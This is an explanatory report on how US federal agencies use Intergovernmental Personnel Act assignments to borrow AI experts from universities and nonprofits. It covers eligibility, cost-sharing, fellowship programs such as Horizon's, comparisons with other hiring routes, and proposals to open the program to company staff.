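# Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments as a route for AI experts into US federal agencies

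## How does an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment work?

An Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment is a temporary posting between a US federal agency and an outside body such as a university, a state government or a nonprofit. The Act allows postings in both directions, but an agency that wants AI expertise uses it to bring people in. A computer science professor might spend two years testing AI models in a government office and then return to the same university job. The university (the home institution) employs the professor (the assignee) throughout.

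For an IPA assignment, an agency can choose the person it wants and sign an agreement with that person's home institution. Ordinary civil service hires answer a public announcement, compete with other applicants, resign from their old jobs and move to a federal salary. An IPA assignee usually stays on the home institution's payroll and health plan and has a job to return to, but the assignment does not lead to a federal career. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, writes the program's regulations. Under the guidance in OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, agencies should not offer assignees permanent appointments, and nobody should use the program to change careers.

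Congress designed the program mainly to send federal employees to help state and local governments. In *Governing by Assignment*, Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) trace the Act, which became law in January 1971, to a worry that these governments lacked the staff to run federally funded social programs. Federal employees went out to draw up job classification systems and train legislators. By the mid-1970s, though, agencies had begun using the program to staff their own offices, and a 1989 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, was subtitled "Intergovernmental Purpose No Longer Emphasized". Congress also opened the program to tribes in 1975, to certain nonprofits in 1978 and to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), such as national laboratories, in 1994. In 2022 assignees filled about one in eight full-time-equivalent positions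 at the National Science Foundation, which funds university research.

### Who can take part

The statute occupies sections 3371 to 3376 of title 5 of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. OPM's regulations are in part 334 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the government keeps a current text online as the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006). Between them they admit these home institutions:

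- state, local and tribal governments, with their agencies;
- accredited US colleges and universities;
- associations of state or local governments, or of their officials;
- nonprofits that pass a test of what they do;
- FFRDCs.

To qualify, a nonprofit must offer, as one of its principal functions, advice, research, education, development or related services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. This need not be its only or largest function. A think tank that briefs agencies on AI policy should qualify easily. A nonprofit laboratory that mostly publishes technical papers would find it harder to show that serving governments or such universities is a main part of its work and not a by-product.

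The agency that wants the assignee decides whether to certify the nonprofit. OPM made these decisions until 1997, when it handed the job to agencies. The nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, its tax letter confirming nonprofit status and any other evidence that it does the relevant work. According to OPM, a certification is permanent, and a second agency may accept it or ask for the papers again. A nonprofit that an agency turns down can ask OPM to reconsider. A nonprofit cannot get certified until it has a current candidate for an assignment, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024), which draws on a placement program the Partnership ran from 2021 to 2023.

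Companies are not on the list of eligible organizations, so a researcher at a commercial AI developer cannot take an IPA assignment from that employer. The researcher would first have to move to an eligible organization and work there in a career position for at least 90 days, as the regulations require. OPM also excludes students in research or teaching assistantships and similar temporary jobs, which rules out most doctoral candidates.

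An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more if the other parties agree. After four continuous years, the assignee must return to the home institution for at least twelve months before starting another. The regulations count successive assignments as continuous if the break between them is 60 days or less. OPM allows part-time and intermittent assignments as well as full-time ones, so a professor could keep teaching and work at an agency one day a week.

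Either the agency or the home institution can end the assignment at any time. Under the regulations, whichever ends it should give 30 days' notice with reasons "where possible", which is weak protection for someone who has moved to Washington. The assignment also ends automatically if the assignee stops working for the home institution, for example by resigning from a university.

The eCFR text, current to June 9, 2026, shows no amendment to part 334, the regulations on these assignments, since 2012. Most of the wording comes from OPM's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), a rewrite meant to make the regulations easier to read. OPM's *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025), issued in March 2025 as guidance under the same Act, covers how states staff federally funded programs for people on low incomes and does not concern assignments.

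### Detail or appointment

An outsider can join the agency through a detail or an appointment. A person on detail works at the agency but remains an employee of the home institution. Most assignees are on detail, according to the Partnership for Public Service. A person on appointment becomes a temporary federal employee for the length of the assignment.

The first difference is pay. The home institution keeps paying a detailee, and the agency reimburses as much of the cost as the two have agreed. Under the U.S. Code, the detailee is entitled to pay from the agency only if the home salary is lower than the federal rate for the duties. Suppose a nonprofit analyst earning $90,000 is detailed to an established federal post with a minimum rate of $110,000. The agency must pay the analyst the $20,000 difference. Under OPM's guidance, the analyst would receive only the home salary if the agency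 instead assigned duties created for the project, with no federal grade.

An appointee receives federal pay, normally at the bottom step of the grade. In grades GS-11 to GS-15 of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, the agency can start someone with superior qualifications at a higher step. This can still mean a large pay cut for a well-paid AI researcher. The statute generally excludes appointees from federal retirement and life insurance, and allows them into the federal health plan only if they lose their existing group coverage because of the appointment. The Partnership's guidebook says appointees can enroll in all three, but the statute takes precedence.

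For most other purposes, an appointee is a federal employee, while a detailee is one only under the laws that the statute lists. These laws cover conduct and political activity, conflicts of interest, financial disclosure, procurement and the misuse of government vehicles. They also include the Federal Tort Claims Act, under which people injured by a federal employee's negligence sue the government instead of the employee. The statute separately gives both kinds of assignee federal compensation for injuries at work. At the US Geological Survey, an Interior Department science agency, the *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program Guidance* applies citizenship requirements to appointments but not to details.

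Agencies disagree about whether an assignee may supervise federal staff. The statute covers only the supervision of the assignee, which it leaves to the two employers. Under OPM guidance, an assignee of either kind may lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not write a federal employee's annual rating, take disciplinary action or give rewards. USGS tells its offices that assignees of either kind may supervise federal employees, without OPM's exceptions. Under the Partnership's guidebook, which is stricter than both, an assignee on detail may not supervise staff, sign documents, or issue grants or policies. But Cui and colleagues point out that an assignee served as interim head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division under President Biden, and the department's own memo called the arrangement a detail. An expert who expects to run a team should get the agency's interpretation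 in writing.

The choice between a detail and an appointment also mattered when the Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025. OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions Extended Federal Civilian Hiring Freeze* (2025) applied the freeze, by then extended to October 15, to civilian appointments of every type and length, apart from exempt categories such as national security. It did not mention IPA assignments. However, according to a summary in FedWeek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, OPM's guidance on a Trump administration freeze let agencies accept outsiders on IPA details but required an exemption to appoint them under the same law. A detail is not an appointment, so the same logic should have held throughout 2025. After the freeze, agencies had to set up committees by November 17, 2025 to approve every new or refilled vacancy, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. An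 appointment to a federal post probably needs that approval, but a detail to project duties probably does not, because it fills no vacancy.

### From first contact to return

Agencies do not normally post these assignments on USAJobs, the federal job board. The Partnership says they come about through personal networks, when an official knows someone in the field or an expert writes to an office whose work fits. OPM wants the agency's managers to initiate the assignment, so an expert with a good idea still needs an office willing to adopt it. The agency's head or a delegate must also judge that the work concerns both organizations and will benefit both.

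The expert next needs the home institution's consent. A professor has to settle who will teach their courses, possibly for several semesters, and whether the university will pay any of the assignment's cost. If the home institution is a nonprofit that no agency has certified, it submits its certification paperwork at this stage.

The assignee, the agency and the home institution then sign a written agreement, often on Optional Form 69 (OF-69), though many agencies have their own version. It sets out the duties, dates, pay, cost split and leave arrangements. OPM also wants it to record the benefit each side expects and how the assignee will use the new skills after returning. A nonprofit signs the standard form in the box for a state or local government agency, a holdover from the program's origins.

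Before the agreement takes effect, the agency's personnel, finance and ethics offices review it. The ethics office checks the candidate's outside interests and may require a financial disclosure form. Some posts need a security clearance, which most candidates will not already hold. The order of approvals varies. USGS sends the draft to its ethics and personnel offices at the same time, while in the Partnership's guidebook a single copy passes from one office to the next. Under the Department of Commerce's *HR Bulletin FY11 134* (2023), which dates from fiscal year 2011, requests go through personnel and legal review to senior officials before the head of the operating unit signs. Commerce includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. At the Department of Energy, some assignments of national laboratory staff go to the Secretary for approval,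 and *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (2025) revised the procedure for those in December 2025.

Agencies do not need OPM's approval for IPA assignments, which is why OPM lists "IPAs are cumbersome to use" as a myth. But the agencies' own approvals take time. The Partnership for Public Service found that processing took three to six months on average. That is quick enough for planning next year's work but too slow for an office that needs help with a model due out next month.

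When the assignment ends, the assignee returns to their home employer. OPM tells agencies to include in the agreement a right to return to the old job or to one of comparable pay, duties and seniority. An assignee from outside the federal government owes it no further service. Under the U.S. Code, only federal employees whom an agency has sent out must work for the government afterwards for as long as the assignment lasted, though descriptions of the program often mention this duty. Outsiders who accept money for travel, relocation or daily living costs must serve for one year or the whole assignment, whichever is shorter, or repay the money, unless they leave for reasons beyond their control or the agency waives the debt.

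### Who bears the cost

The agency and the home institution negotiate how to split the assignee's salary and benefits, which is known as cost-sharing. The agency may pay all, some or none. OPM's principle is that whoever gains more from the assignment should pay more, with an exception for organizations that cannot afford their share.

In a hypothetical case, a university researcher earns $180,000 a year, and benefits cost the university another 30 percent, or $54,000, for a total of $234,000. The researcher goes on a one-year, full-time detail to project duties, with no travel or relocation costs.

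| Share the agency repays | Agency bears | University bears | Researcher's salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $234,000 | $0 | $180,000 |
| Half | $117,000 | $117,000 | $180,000 |
| None | $0 | $234,000 | $180,000 |

The researcher's pay is the same in every row because the university runs the payroll and bills the agency afterwards. Full repayment leaves the university $234,000 to hire someone to cover the teaching, but with no repayment it has to fund both the absent researcher's full salary and a substitute. The difference between the top and bottom rows is $468,000 over two years.

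OPM promotes the program to agencies partly by saying that an assignment can cost them nothing. But the Partnership for Public Service calls agreements without repayment "exceptionally rare", and its guidebook starts from the presumption that the side asking for the exchange, usually the agency, benefits most. The agency's budget can matter as much as which side benefits. In one of the guidebook's examples, an agency and a home institution agree to split a $200,000 package equally, but the agency then finds that it has only $75,000. The guidebook advises asking the home institution to cover the other $25,000 for the sake of the candidate's development. The home institution may get such sums from a foundation instead of using its own funds.

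## Who has entered federal AI work this way, and what part do fellowships play?

Nobody knows how many people serve in federal agencies on IPA assignments, or how many of them work on AI. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (January 2022) gives a partial count for fiscal years 2016 to 2020. The audit covered the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Fewer than 100 people from outside the federal government began an assignment at each agency in any one year. These outside participants were all on detail and made up less than 1 percent of each agency's civilian workforce.

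GAO picked these agencies because they seemed likely to use the program often, which means many others probably use it less. But it left out the National Science Foundation (NSF), which it had audited in 2018 and which relies heavily on assignees. GAO also reviewed 53 individual agreements. It had asked the agencies for a varied set, including some that ended early, so the 53 show the range of assignments but not how common each kind is.

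Officials gave GAO several reasons for the low numbers. Those at all four agencies said program offices might not know the option existed. Energy officials had seen candidates decline because of legal limits on dealing with the government after an assignment. NASA once asked home institutions to bear at least 10 percent of the cost, but dropped the rule in 2010 because most of its partner universities could not pay. Officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, pointed to the agency's limit on the salaries it would reimburse, which was $181,500 in 2020. DARPA exceeded its limit in two of the 11 agreements GAO reviewed there.

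### Why there is no government-wide count

Agencies must report IPA appointments to OPM's central personnel database, but they do not have to report assignments made as details. The database therefore misses most people who join agencies on IPA assignments. The Department of Energy told GAO that 53 outsiders had joined it on assignments between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's database showed only one. The department's figure matches the 53 agreements by coincidence.

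GAO recommended that OPM set up a process to collect complete figures on details. OPM refused, arguing that new reporting requirements would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the program. It added that agencies already kept accurate records. GAO answered that OPM could ask for those records at regular intervals. The auditors had asked for them, and every agency except Defense had supplied complete data on time.

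GAO had the stronger argument. OPM officials had also told the auditors that they did not review the program because their data showed that agencies rarely used it, but those same data did not count details. OPM still rejects the recommendation and plans no action on it, according to its *GAO-IG Act Reporting for Budget Fiscal Year 2026*, which mentions work completed in December 2025.

OPM's database cannot show how many assignees have worked at CAISI or its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, or how many assignments ended during the federal staff cuts that began in 2025. Those figures have to come from the agencies. NSF should be the easiest to check, because its annual budget requests include the number of assignees. The cuts also affected OPM's data staff, and OPM says they disrupted its plan to publish government payroll data by late fiscal year 2026.

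### Where assignees are concentrated

A few research and science policy offices depend on the program far more than GAO's averages suggest. At NSF, assignees were 12.3 percent of staff in 2022, and Cui and colleagues found that their number had nearly doubled since 1999. They put the share at DARPA at about half of all staff, citing a 2015 report by the National Academy of Public Administration. That figure is old, but it is compatible with GAO's because DARPA is small compared with the Defense Department's civilian workforce. DARPA can rely on assignees while the department as a whole barely uses them.

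Among offices close to AI policy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the clearest example of IPA use. In response to a Freedom of Information Act request, OSTP listed 32 IPA assignments between January 21, 2021 and August 12, 2022. Eighteen of the assignees came from organizations other than universities, such as nonprofits and federally funded research and development centers. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, OSTP had four assignees among 71 staff. Use of the program probably grew under President Biden, but by less than a comparison of four with 32 implies, because the 32 includes every assignment over 19 months and the four is a headcount.

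### What assignees have done in AI

Cui and colleagues sort incoming assignments into three uses, which they call staffing, leadership and projects.

In a staffing assignment, the outsider fills one of an office's ordinary roles. An agency can start an office this way before it has a budget for one. The original members of the Obama administration's Social and Behavioral Sciences Team, which applied psychology to government programs, were all on IPA agreements. An AI example is Benjamin Buchanan, who came to the Biden White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, to help develop the administration's AI policies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), government documents show that Jason Matheny, a senior White House official and CSET's founding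 director, hired Buchanan under the IPA.

Leadership assignments put an outsider in charge of an office or in a senior role with authority to represent the agency. Such assignees have testified before Congress and signed legal settlements. Lynne Parker was on an IPA agreement while serving as deputy chief technology officer at OSTP and heading the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI research. Parker issued recommendations on strengthening the country's AI research and contributed to the government's strategic plan for it. Gil Alterovitz, the first director of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, was probably an assignee too. Cui and colleagues infer this from biographies that describe Alterovitz as a professor and a federal official at the same time, but this evidence is not conclusive.

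A project assignment covers a defined piece of work and is often part-time. The Internal Revenue Service, for instance, brings in outside researchers to analyze tax data. DARPA took on a program manager from an FFRDC to develop and run AI programs, and officials told GAO that the work led to major innovations in voice recognition. Cui and colleagues count this as a project, although they treat DARPA's use of assignees in general as staffing. A program manager who fills a standard job by running a research program fits both descriptions. In a clearer example of a project, a university researcher at the Army Futures Command planned and evaluated work on adapting robotic perception for military medicine.

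These examples come from an audit, a law review article and a records request. They show that assignees have managed AI research and helped write national policy, but there are too few to know which kind of work is most common.

### How Horizon's fellowship works

Assignments usually come about through personal contacts, so an AI engineer who knows nobody in government is unlikely to hear about one. Fellowship programs can introduce such people to government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a nonprofit founded in 2022, does this for people in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies.

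Horizon's co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, previously recruited staff for CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalled meeting candidates who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. He found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Horizon was an attempt to teach policy to technical people instead.

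Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows. Horizon looks for expertise in a technology but does not require policy experience. Applicants answer written questions, give references, sit for interviews and complete a short paid work test. Applications were due by August 30, 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

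| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, including leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

Fellows at every level also receive $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A second term is possible. The senior level is new, and pay has risen since 2023, when most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000.

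Training runs from January to March 2027. It is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs, and it ends with a weekend in Washington. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practice skills such as writing memos. In April and May they approach the offices that interest them, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Fellows choose among any offers they receive from hosts. Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a match and that most get more than one offer. Work usually starts in the summer. Horizon then pays their salaries, and the host organization directs and supervises their work.

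Horizon has grown quickly. In an early 2026 job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, it reported more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in training or placement for 2026, its largest cohort. These totals combine three kinds of host:

- federal agencies, including the Departments of Commerce, State, and Health and Human Services, as well as DARPA;
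- Congress, including the Senate Commerce Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party;
- think tanks, including the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Only Horizon's agency placements could be IPA assignments that bring outsiders into agencies, so the number of Horizon assignees must be well below the reported total. Some of those fellows also do not work on AI. Zwetsloot, asked by The Chronicle of Philanthropy for highlights of the first year, described a fellow who helped run the health department's program for free Covid tests and masks. Horizon reports that more than 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time roles "in policy and government", a category broader than federal agency jobs.

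In 2026 Horizon added a program that places people only in the executive branch, so every placement could be an IPA assignment, which is not true of its main fellowship. Ogar (2026) reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* that the program recruits experienced people for work on AI security, with placements to begin as soon as possible. Fellows must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers those who hold or have held a security clearance. Pay starts at $170,000 for fellows and $250,000 for senior fellows.

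### Whether Horizon's agency fellows are IPA assignees

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* states that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows nonprofits such as Horizon to pay fellows who work in Congress or the administration. This is doubtful for Congress, because the Act's definition of a federal agency names the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but not the offices of members or committees. The statement is correct for eligible nonprofits placing fellows in the executive branch, but it does not establish that any particular Horizon fellow served on an IPA assignment.

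Horizon's arrangement resembles a detail in that an outside organization pays the fellow and a federal office directs the fellow's daily work. A detail for which the agency repaid nothing would be unusual, since repaying all or most of an assignee's salary and benefits was the most common arrangement at the agencies GAO audited. The 2027 call does not mention the Act or name the fellow's legal employer, and paying a fellowship salary does not by itself make the payer a home institution.

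The main difficulty is the rule requiring 90 days in a career position at the home institution. Under the 2027 call, Horizon starts paying fellows only when their placement begins, so a fellow who joined its payroll on the first day at an agency would not qualify through Horizon. The part-time training may not count, since fellows can do it while working for someone else. It is also unclear whether a 12-month fellowship is a career position.

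Horizon and its fellows could avoid the timing problem in several ways. Horizon could employ agency fellows earlier than its general call suggests, or a fellow's university could remain the employer and serve as the home institution. A fellow could also spend the first year at a think tank and the second at an agency, a sequence Zwetsloot described in 2023, and by then might have been on Horizon's payroll long enough. The rapid response program allows less time for delay. If Horizon hired someone in mid-August 2026, shortly after applications closed, that person could not begin an assignment from Horizon until mid-November. Someone whose current employer was eligible and willing to act as the home institution could start sooner.

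The signed agreements would show which of these arrangements, if any, Horizon and the agencies use. Until they are available, readers can't assume that a Horizon fellow is an IPA assignee.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, recruits scientific and technical experts for federal agencies through its Talent Hub. The federation's *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) offers managers guidance on bringing in such people through an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment or through Schedule A(r), a separate authority for hiring fellows as temporary federal employees. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* also identifies the IPA as one of the mechanisms for placing the hub's "Impact Fellows". The title of fellow does not reveal a person's legal status, because one Impact Fellow could be on a university's payroll under the IPA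 while another is a federal employee under Schedule A(r).

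## How well does the route meet the government's need for AI expertise?

An IPA assignment suits an agency that wants a university or nonprofit researcher for a limited period and can wait several months. Agencies cannot use it to bring in staff from AI companies, who make up the largest group of experts, and it is rarely quick enough for an emergency.

### The case for borrowing experts

Most people who know how to test and secure advanced AI work outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study by the legal think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes where these experts work and how agencies could bring them in during an AI crisis. It draws on interviews with current and former officials, conversations with outside experts, and public information. At the time, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had slightly more than 20 staff, while companies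 such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employed hundreds of safety and security researchers. Other experts worked at universities, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and nonprofits, or independently. LawAI calls its account a best guess, because companies are reluctant to describe their teams and even the government has no full list of its own specialists. Better data probably wouldn't reverse so large an imbalance, though.

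The government has also struggled to keep its technical staff. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and LawAI notes that some of them have since left. Nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, resigned in April 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026).

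Pay is one reason agencies struggle to recruit AI experts. The top base salary on the General Schedule was about $163,000 in 2025, while leading researchers at AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. IPA assignments cannot bring in those researchers because their employers are ineligible, but they can help agencies recruit a professor who earns more than the federal rate and would never give up tenure for a government job. Cui and colleagues quote an NSF official who told Congress in 1989 that the program was "a bit of a relief valve" for this reason.

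Assignees can also cost less than contractors. GSA reimburses universities $175,000 a year for each senior academic who evaluates government programs and $125,000 for each junior one. Cui and colleagues calculate that this equals $62 to $88 an hour, compared with an average of $239 for contractors doing similar work. The real saving is probably smaller, since a contractor's rate normally covers management and overhead that the agency must provide for an assignee.

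### What the advocates recommend

The Partnership for Public Service asks Congress to streamline both the IPA and programs that rotate staff between government and companies. Its other recommendations include market-based pay, faster security clearances and better-staffed personnel offices. The Partnership does not specify which steps in the IPA process Congress should cut.

Cui and colleagues propose a more detailed plan, in which a single agency, preferably GSA, would run a matching program for project assignments. Agencies would describe the projects they need help with, and GSA would match them with experts once or twice a year. Many of these experts would work part-time. Agencies with large programs of their own, such as NSF and NASA, could stay out.

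A matching program would help experts who lack contacts in government, and people who know the rules would handle the paperwork. Some agencies wrongly believe that assignees may not deal with their home institutions at all because any contact would create a financial conflict of interest, which makes part-time assignments impossible. OPM and the Office of Government Ethics could correct this misreading with a joint regulation, but Cui and colleagues warn that a badly drafted rule could disrupt arrangements that already work.

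They also recommend using academics to help oversee AI contracts. Procurement officials often lack the technical knowledge to tell a sound AI product from a worthless one. NASA already lets assignees on detail advise contracting officers on technical merit, though the assignees cannot sign or terminate contracts. This seems like a good use of the program, because the agency needs an independent judgment for a limited time and a federal employee still makes the decision.

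LawAI treats expanding the IPA as a fallback. It would prefer that Congress create a new hiring authority for AI security experts, or a national reserve of specialists who already hold clearances.

None of these proposals is specifically about CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). LawAI comes closest to the center's work by naming METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as a likely source of assignees. The center wants AI engineers, cybersecurity and biology experts, and researchers who know how to measure AI systems, according to NIST, its parent agency. Universities and nonprofits employ such people. In December 2025 the center planned to find them through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and nonprofit collaborations,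 ExecutiveGov reported. A nonprofit collaboration could include an IPA assignment, but the announcement as reported did not mention IPA assignments.

Placing an assignee at the center may now be harder. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. An assignment needs a manager to request and supervise it, and an academic may hesitate to join an office that does not publish.

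### How assignments compare with other ways of hiring

LawAI compared hiring authorities on whom an agency can hire, how the process works, how long it takes, who pays, what work is allowed and how conflict-of-interest rules apply. It considered only methods that skip or shorten the usual competition among applicants, and only US citizens who would serve for days, weeks or a few months in a crisis. An agency filling a two-year research post might reasonably rank the options differently.

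Besides IPA assignments, LawAI favored two kinds of appointment. Schedule A is a set of OPM-approved exceptions for jobs where competitive examination is impractical. Expert and consultant appointments bring in specialists for temporary or occasional work. LawAI gave less attention to direct hire, which lets agencies skip rating and ranking applicants when candidates are scarce or the need is critical. Agencies must still post the job publicly, and they generally use direct hire for permanent staff.

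| | IPA assignment | Schedule A | Expert or consultant | Direct hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, governments, FFRDCs and certain nonprofits | Usually anyone; one category is only for university faculty | Any suitable specialist, including company staff | Qualified applicants from any employer |
| Who pays | Agency, home institution or both | Agency | Agency, unless the expert waives pay | Agency |
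| How long | Two years, plus up to two more | 60 days a year for critical needs; up to four years for fellowships | Usually one year, renewable; no limit for as-needed work | Usually permanent |
| What work | Almost any, with limits on supervising staff | Varies by category; critical-need posts can cover regular staff work | No regular staff work and no supervising | The regular duties of the post |
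| How fast | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Weeks or months | Potentially quick, but needs internal review | Often slower than Schedule A; days in rare cases |

Speed is a weaker argument for the IPA than its supporters suggest. Cui and colleagues call the process "relatively quick", but they report that ordinary civil service hiring takes 106 days on average, which is within the usual range for arranging an IPA assignment. The two figures may not cover the same steps, but they give no reason to think an assignment saves time.

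For an urgent task lasting a few weeks, Schedule A looks better than an IPA assignment. The agency needs no agreement with the person's employer, and LawAI thinks the critical-need category could bring someone in within days or a couple of weeks. The agency has to pay the whole federal salary, but 60 days' pay is a modest sum.

### Delays, clearances and citizenship

Part of the delay in an IPA assignment comes from negotiating the agreement. Lawyers for the agency and the home institution may exchange several drafts, especially the first time. LawAI estimates that they could finish in days during a crisis, but that an agency dealing with many institutions at once might need two weeks or more.

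LawAI proposes signing agreements in advance. Assignees would complete the paperwork, get their clearances and keep working at their home institutions until the agency called them. These as-needed assignments would still expire after four years at most, even if no crisis had occurred. A home institution might also cancel one during a crisis to keep its own AI experts. One expert told LawAI that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for an assignment even in ordinary times with plenty of notice.

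Security clearances can take longer than the hiring. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, according to LawAI. Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more. Some agencies grant interim clearances, but these may allow so little access that the expert cannot do much. Drug use in the year before the application, including marijuana use that state law allows, often disqualifies an applicant.

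Assignees avoid the wait for a security clearance if their work is unclassified or they already hold a clearance, although a new agency can take weeks or months to accept an existing one. Many researchers at federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) already hold clearances, so LawAI considers these centers the easiest source of outside help. They include MITRE and the RAND Corporation, which both do research on AI security.

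Citizenship rules exclude many of the remaining candidates. Noncitizens cannot hold security clearances, though some can get limited access to classified information. Annual spending laws also stop most agencies from paying noncitizens, with exceptions for groups such as refugees and permanent residents who are seeking citizenship. According to White House figures cited by LawAI, noncitizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that US institutions awarded in 2022.

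Cui and colleagues suggest that a university could pay the whole salary of a noncitizen on detail, which would get around the spending laws because the agency would not be paying the noncitizen. They know of no agency that has tried this. It would work only for unclassified projects, and only if the university agreed to forgo repayment, which is rare.

### Letting company staff take part

LawAI regards the exclusion of companies as the IPA's biggest limitation, but how much this matters depends on the skill an agency needs. Nonprofits such as METR can supply people who evaluate models, and university laboratories can supply experts in attacks that trick or corrupt AI systems. Agencies would find it harder to recruit experts in preventing the misuse of commercial AI products, because more of them work at companies.

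LawAI proposes that Congress either open the IPA to companies that employ AI security experts or create a separate exchange program for them. The Defense Department already has such a program, the Public-Private Talent Exchange, which Congress approved in the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2017. Under LawAI's proposal, company staff would have to be recognized experts in a relevant field, and the agency would have to show that it could not meet its need through other hiring authorities. Congress could also restrict the program to national security, public health or public safety.

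LawAI suggests several safeguards against corporate influence:

- shorter time limits than for other assignments;
- a duty on agencies to tell Congress when they use the program;
- a ban on certain tasks, such as writing regulations or making discretionary policy decisions.

It is wary of requiring a declared emergency. Agencies might stretch the definition, and they could not recruit people before the emergency began.

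LawAI argues that these assignments would carry less risk than ordinary ones because the work would be brief and technical. This is persuasive for a task such as repairing a compromised system, but less so when the technical finding matters to the expert's employer. Suppose an engineer on loan from an AI developer helps determine whether the developer's model caused a cyberattack. The work might last a week and involve no policy decision, yet the finding could seriously harm the company. Congress could bar company staff from working on incidents involving their employer's products, but that would sometimes exclude the people who understand the system best.

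Company staff can already serve as experts or consultants, and those who waive federal pay may keep their company salaries. But they are not allowed to do work that the agency's regular employees do. Opening the IPA to company staff would therefore matter most where an agency has its own AI team and needs more people for the same work.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, proposes drawing on company staff without the IPA, through a reserve of technical experts who could help the government without interrupting their private careers. The reserve would build on Tech Force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* describes Tech Force as an OPM program launched in December 2025 to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years.

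### Whether temporary staff build lasting capacity

Departing assignees take a lot of knowledge with them. An agency that can keep borrowing people may also put off creating permanent posts. Cui and colleagues accept that temporary assignments cannot fundamentally change the federal workforce. Cui's coauthor Daniel Ho had a similar worry about federal AI hiring in general. In comments that Stanford Law School republished in 2024, he praised OPM for allowing direct hire for AI jobs but warned that the government's "talent surge" could become a "talent blip". OPM had not yet forecast how many AI workers agencies needed or created a job category for them.

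Cui and colleagues reply that without an assignee, an agency would often have nobody in the role. They write that temporary assignments are "vastly superior to not governing at all". This is a good answer when an agency has no realistic chance of hiring a permanent expert, but their evidence comes from interviews, documents and individual cases, which cannot show how often this is the case. LawAI adds that AI changes so quickly that the people with the most current knowledge are usually those still working at the frontier. Keeping hundreds of them on the federal payroll in case of a crisis would also be very expensive.

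The objection matters more for some kinds of work than others. A professor who spends six months helping an agency judge bids for an AI contract can leave without creating a gap. Model testing needs more continuity because the government has to repeat it whenever developers release more capable systems. Someone has to maintain the tests, remember why earlier ones failed and train the next assignee. NSF can manage a constant turnover of assignees partly because other staff fill most of its positions. An office of 20 people would find the same turnover much harder to manage.

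Federal employment does not guarantee continuity either. Staff resigned from the Defense Digital Service, and Tech Force placements last only two years. The Partnership wants Congress to ask each agency how many technical positions it must fill over the next two years. Congress could then see where assignees are covering a short-term need and where they are filling in for permanent staff the agency has not hired.

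## Do assignments paid for from outside give funders influence over agencies?

Outside money has helped determine who works in federal science and AI offices. No public evidence shows that a funder has used an IPA assignment to change an agency's decision on AI. But the law might not prevent it, because the main conflict-of-interest rule covers an assignee's home institution but generally not its donors.

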